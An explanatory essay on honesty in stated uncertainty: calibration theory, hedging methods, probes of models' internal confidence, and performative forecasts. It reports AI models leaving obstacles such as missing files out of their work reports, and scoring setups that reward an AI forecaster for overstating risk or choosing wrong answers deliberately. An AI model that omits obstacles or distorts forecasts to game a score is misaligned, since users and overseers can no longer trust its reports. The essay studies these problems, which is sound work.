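Honesty about uncertainty can mean more than calibration. A report is sincere if the stated confidence matches the model's internal estimate, and candid if it volunteers what the reader needs to know. A model that always says 50% is calibrated if half its answers are right, but it isn't sincere if its internal estimates differ from 50%. A model that is nearly certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and says so, is sincere but wrong. A model that gives its program a 60% chance of working may be calibrated and sincere, but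 it isn't candid if it leaves out that the program needs a file the user has deleted.

A proper score penalizes a model that always says 50%, giving it a Brier score of 0.25 when it could have scored 0. A calibration reward therefore pushes a model to report the distinctions it can make, but only on questions that somebody checks.

### Why forecasters expect to be calibrated

In the 1980s, statisticians and philosophers asked how much calibration proves about a forecaster. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that coherent forecasters, whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, must be certain of being calibrated in the long run if they see each outcome before making the next forecast. When they say 70%, they believe that rain has a 70% chance given everything they have seen, including their own past errors. They therefore expect their errors to average out to zero,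 both overall and on any set of days they select without knowing the outcome, such as all days that follow a wet one.

Dawid thought this was a problem for the theory of coherence. Suppose a forecaster states a median for each day's high temperature in Denver, and the actual temperature is higher on 800 of 1,000 days. Most people would conclude that the forecaster's medians are too low. A coherent forecaster has to attribute the whole record to chance and still give even odds that the next temperature will be above the median. Dawid recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities like the output of a statistical system and correct them when the record is bad, even though this is incoherent. Kadane replied in a published comment that coherence only requires beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no other day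 is also coherent.

Dawid doubted that any coherent set of beliefs could guarantee its own calibration, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld argued in 1985 that long-run calibration under feedback gives no reason to prefer one coherent opinion to another, since every coherent forecaster is sure of achieving it. He also pointed out that in the short run, a forecaster can improve a calibration score by misreporting. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% nine times and it rained on five of those days. Today the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 95%. Announcing 95% gives an expected reliability term, where lower is better, of about 0.024 over the ten days. Announcing 70% gives about 0.012, because another wet day would bring the rate of rain on the 70% days closer to 70%.

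### Calibration without knowledge

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who is allowed to randomize can become calibrated on any sequence of events without knowing anything about them.

Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a simple method for doing so. The forecaster keeps a record of how many wet days followed each stated probability, and compares it with the number there should have been. Suppose the record for two neighboring probabilities is:

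| Stated probability | Days | Expected wet days | Actual wet days | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 11 | +3 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 9 | −1 |

The forecaster now announces 40% with probability one quarter and 50% with probability three quarters. Rain would tend to increase the surplus at 40% and reduce the shortfall at 50%, while a dry day would do the opposite. The surplus is three times as large as the shortfall, so choosing 50% three times as often makes the two effects nearly cancel, whether or not it rains.

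If some probability already has a difference of zero, the forecaster announces that one. Otherwise, a suitable pair always exists. Forecasts of 0% can only have too many wet days and forecasts of 100% can only have too few, so the difference must change sign somewhere in between. If the forecaster uses steps of one percentage point, a slight variant of the method brings the average calibration error down to half a point in the long run.

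The forecaster has to randomize because the proof allows the weather to depend on the forecast. If it rained exactly when the forecast was below 50%, every predictable forecaster would be badly calibrated. The forecaster doesn't need to randomize under a slightly weaker definition of calibration, which pools nearly equal forecasts.

Foster and Hart call this "backcasting", because the method corrects the past record without predicting anything. They suggest that it may help explain why good calibration is so common, though they don't claim that real forecasters use it deliberately. It can't fully explain the Philadelphia forecasters' results, because their probabilities also separated wet periods from dry ones.

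More demanding tests have a similar weakness. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011) describes a theorem by Alvaro Sandroni about tests that end after a fixed number of days and that a forecaster who gives the true probabilities will almost always pass. For any such test, a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can also pass with high probability by using some randomized strategy, though the strategy may be impractical. Lance Fortnow and Vohra constructed a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers efficiently, which nobody is thought to be able to do.

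### What a proper score adds

The usual reply is that nobody should judge forecasters by calibration alone. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, recommend the Brier score because it also rewards resolution, which requires knowledge of the weather. They also show that a forecaster with good resolution can become calibrated without losing that resolution. Each day, the forecaster replaces the intended forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same intended forecast. In the long run, this lowers the Brier score by at least the reliability term, even if the weather changes over time. Like any recalibration, it would not help with the model that always gives 50%.

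The Brier score has no absolute standard. If rain is as unpredictable as a coin toss, 0.25 is the best long-run score anyone can get. A score of 0.25 may therefore come from an ignorant forecaster or from one who knows everything that can be known. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing two forecasters but can't validate one alone. Likewise, a language model's mediocre Brier score doesn't show whether the model withheld information or never had it.

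Which of two forecasters ranks higher can depend on the choice of score. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove that a method that guarantees calibration under the Brier score also guarantees it under every other bounded proper score. Resolution doesn't carry over in this way, so the ranking of two perfectly calibrated forecasters can reverse when the Brier score is replaced by another proper score. This can happen, for example, when one is better at identifying days with almost no chance of rain and the other is better at identifying days when rain is nearly certain.

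Calibration is still useful. A traveler who lands in a new city can use a calibrated forecast to decide whether to carry an umbrella, without studying the local forecaster's habits or beliefs. Foster and Hart describe a large online retailer whose sales forecasts were so badly calibrated that its buyers had learned to order more than the forecast amounts. When the retailer switched to a more accurate and calibrated model, it lost money until the buyers stopped making that correction.

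### Looking for an internal estimate

Nobody could measure what forecasters at The Weather Channel believed when the company overstated the chance of rain, but researchers can examine a language model's internal state. They train a probe, a simple classifier that uses this state to estimate whether the model's answer is right, and compare that estimate with the model's stated confidence.

The probe's estimate is usually better than the model's stated confidence. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested the forecasting model EF-8B on 3,020 forecasts. Forecasts stated with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those stated with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for the stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes did better than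 stated confidence in all three subjects it tested.

If a probe is better calibrated than a model's stated confidence, that is only weak evidence that the model is insincere. Researchers fit the probe to answers they have already graded, so some of its calibration comes from those grades. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe fitted to trivia questions stayed calibrated on other factual questions. On mathematics it still ranked answers usefully, but its probabilities were inaccurate. The probe's higher AUROC on factual questions is stronger evidence, because fitting it to graded answers can't add information about a new answer that the model's internal state doesn't contain.

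A probe may also succeed by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that early in a model's reasoning, the internal state added little to a prediction that already accounted for the question's difficulty. The internal state could still help separate right from wrong answers to the same question, which difficulty can't explain. In some models, a probe may find little information about whether the answer will be right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that a probe applied just before the answer had an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as the 0.62 for recalibrated token probabilities.

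It is also unclear whether a model has a single internal estimate that it could report sincerely. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three ways of estimating internal confidence to seven models, and they gave different results for how faithful the same responses were. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes an experiment by Kumaran in which models answered a question, stated their confidence and later either committed to the answer or abstained. The stated confidence predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model that says 90% may therefore be accurately reporting how firmly it will stick to its answer, but users would easily mistake this for the chance that the answer is right. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) instead interprets stated confidence, in the models and task it studied, as working like a yes-or-no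 check on whether the output looked plausible.

### Whether calibration training makes models sincere

Suppose a model's internal estimate is 90% for a group of answers that are right 75% of the time. A calibration reward can correct the estimate, or it can leave the estimate unchanged and teach the model to write 75% whenever its internal estimate is 90%, which makes the model calibrated but less sincere. Dawid similarly asked how people who recalibrate their forecasts can assign two probabilities to one event. For most users the substitution is harmless, since 75% is more accurate. It could do harm in a new subject where the internal estimate of 90% is right.

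Developers can also train for sincerity directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) calls this goal faithful calibration and scores a response as 1 minus the average gap between expressed and internal confidence. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) reports that training substantially narrowed this gap in several models. The method compares the model's wording with the model's own uncertainty, so it needs no answer key, but it also doesn't correct misconceptions.

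There is only indirect evidence on whether a calibration reward also brings a model's stated confidence closer to its internal estimate. Damani and colleagues fitted a probe to the final layer of a model trained only for correctness and compared it with the confidence stated by their RLCR model, which was trained with a calibration reward. On HotpotQA, the probe had an AUROC of 0.55 and an ECE of 0.10, while RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69 and an ECE of 0.03. On unfamiliar tasks, the AUROC was 0.53 for the probe and 0.68 for RLCR. Calibration training therefore produced stated confidence that was more informative than this probe. But the two measures came from different models, and the probe was weak, since the correctness-trained model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72. A direct test would fit probes to one model before and after calibration training and measure whether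 its stated confidence had moved closer to the probe's estimate, especially on subjects outside the training data.

*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* found that reasoning training alone did not make models express their internal uncertainty more faithfully.

### Obstacles left out of a report

A report can mislead by leaving something out, even if every number in it is right. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, the new models more often left out obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as the older model on most alignment tests, and instructions that OpenAI added to its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce the omissions.

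A confidence score can warn a user that a task probably failed without explaining why. Suppose missing files block 20% of an agent's tasks and it completes the rest. If it always states 80% confidence, it is calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16. A reward based on the Brier score would train it to state low confidence on the blocked tasks. But a user who reads "5%" still doesn't know which file to restore, and naming the file would not improve the agent's score. Similarly, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain gets the same score with or without a warning that any rain will cause a flash flood.

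Developers could reward an agent for including the missing information by scoring a reader's forecasts, as Band and colleagues did. A second model would read the agent's report and estimate the probability that the program runs or that all the input files were present. An agent that didn't mention the missing file would then receive a lower reward. But this only covers questions the developer thought to ask, and the most important omission may be one nobody anticipated.

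### Forecasts that change the outcome

A proper score makes honesty the best strategy only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on scoring rules makes this assumption, and that McCarthy stated it explicitly in 1956. A rain forecast doesn't affect whether it rains, but a model that rates its own answers also chooses those answers, so some rewards encourage it to give wrong ones deliberately. Public forecasts about what people will do may also affect the outcome.

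Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if the forecast alarms them. If the system announces a probability *p*, the actual probability of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

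Three forecasts are honest in the sense that they are still accurate after publication, namely 10%, 60% and 90%. None of them gets the best expected Brier score:

| Announced probability | Actual probability of a run | Expected Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system gets its best score by announcing that a run is certain. This overstates the risk by about 5 percentage points, but it also makes the outcome more predictable, which helps the score more than the error hurts it.

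A little calculus gives the size of the distortion. The expected penalty is *p*² + *f*(*p*)(1 − 2*p*). If the best forecast lies between 0% and 100%, it satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × (*p* − ½),

where *f*′(*p*) is the number of points by which the actual probability rises for each point added to the forecast. Suppose that number is 0.2 and the honest forecast is 80%. The forecaster then does best by announcing 90%, and the event happens 82% of the time. If the forecast has no influence, *f*′(*p*) is zero and honesty is again the best strategy.

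Changing the score doesn't fully solve the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under every strictly proper score, the only honest forecast sometimes isn't the one that scores best. For events with two possible outcomes, they can design a score that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, provided the forecast has limited influence on the outcome. This is impossible with three or more outcomes. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that proper scores can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of scores that avoids this in a model with two outcomes.

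The way developers train a forecasting model may matter more than the score. Training on events that have already happened gives the model no reward for influencing them, because a forecast written today can't change last year's election. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that some procedures lead to honest forecasts even when the forecasts affect outcomes. One is to refit the model repeatedly to the outcomes that followed its previous forecasts, treating those outcomes as fixed.

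But an honest forecast can still do damage. In the bank example, a system that announces a 90% chance of a run is calibrated and sincere, and it could also disclose everything it has found about the bank. A run would still be nine times as likely as if an equally honest system had announced 10%.
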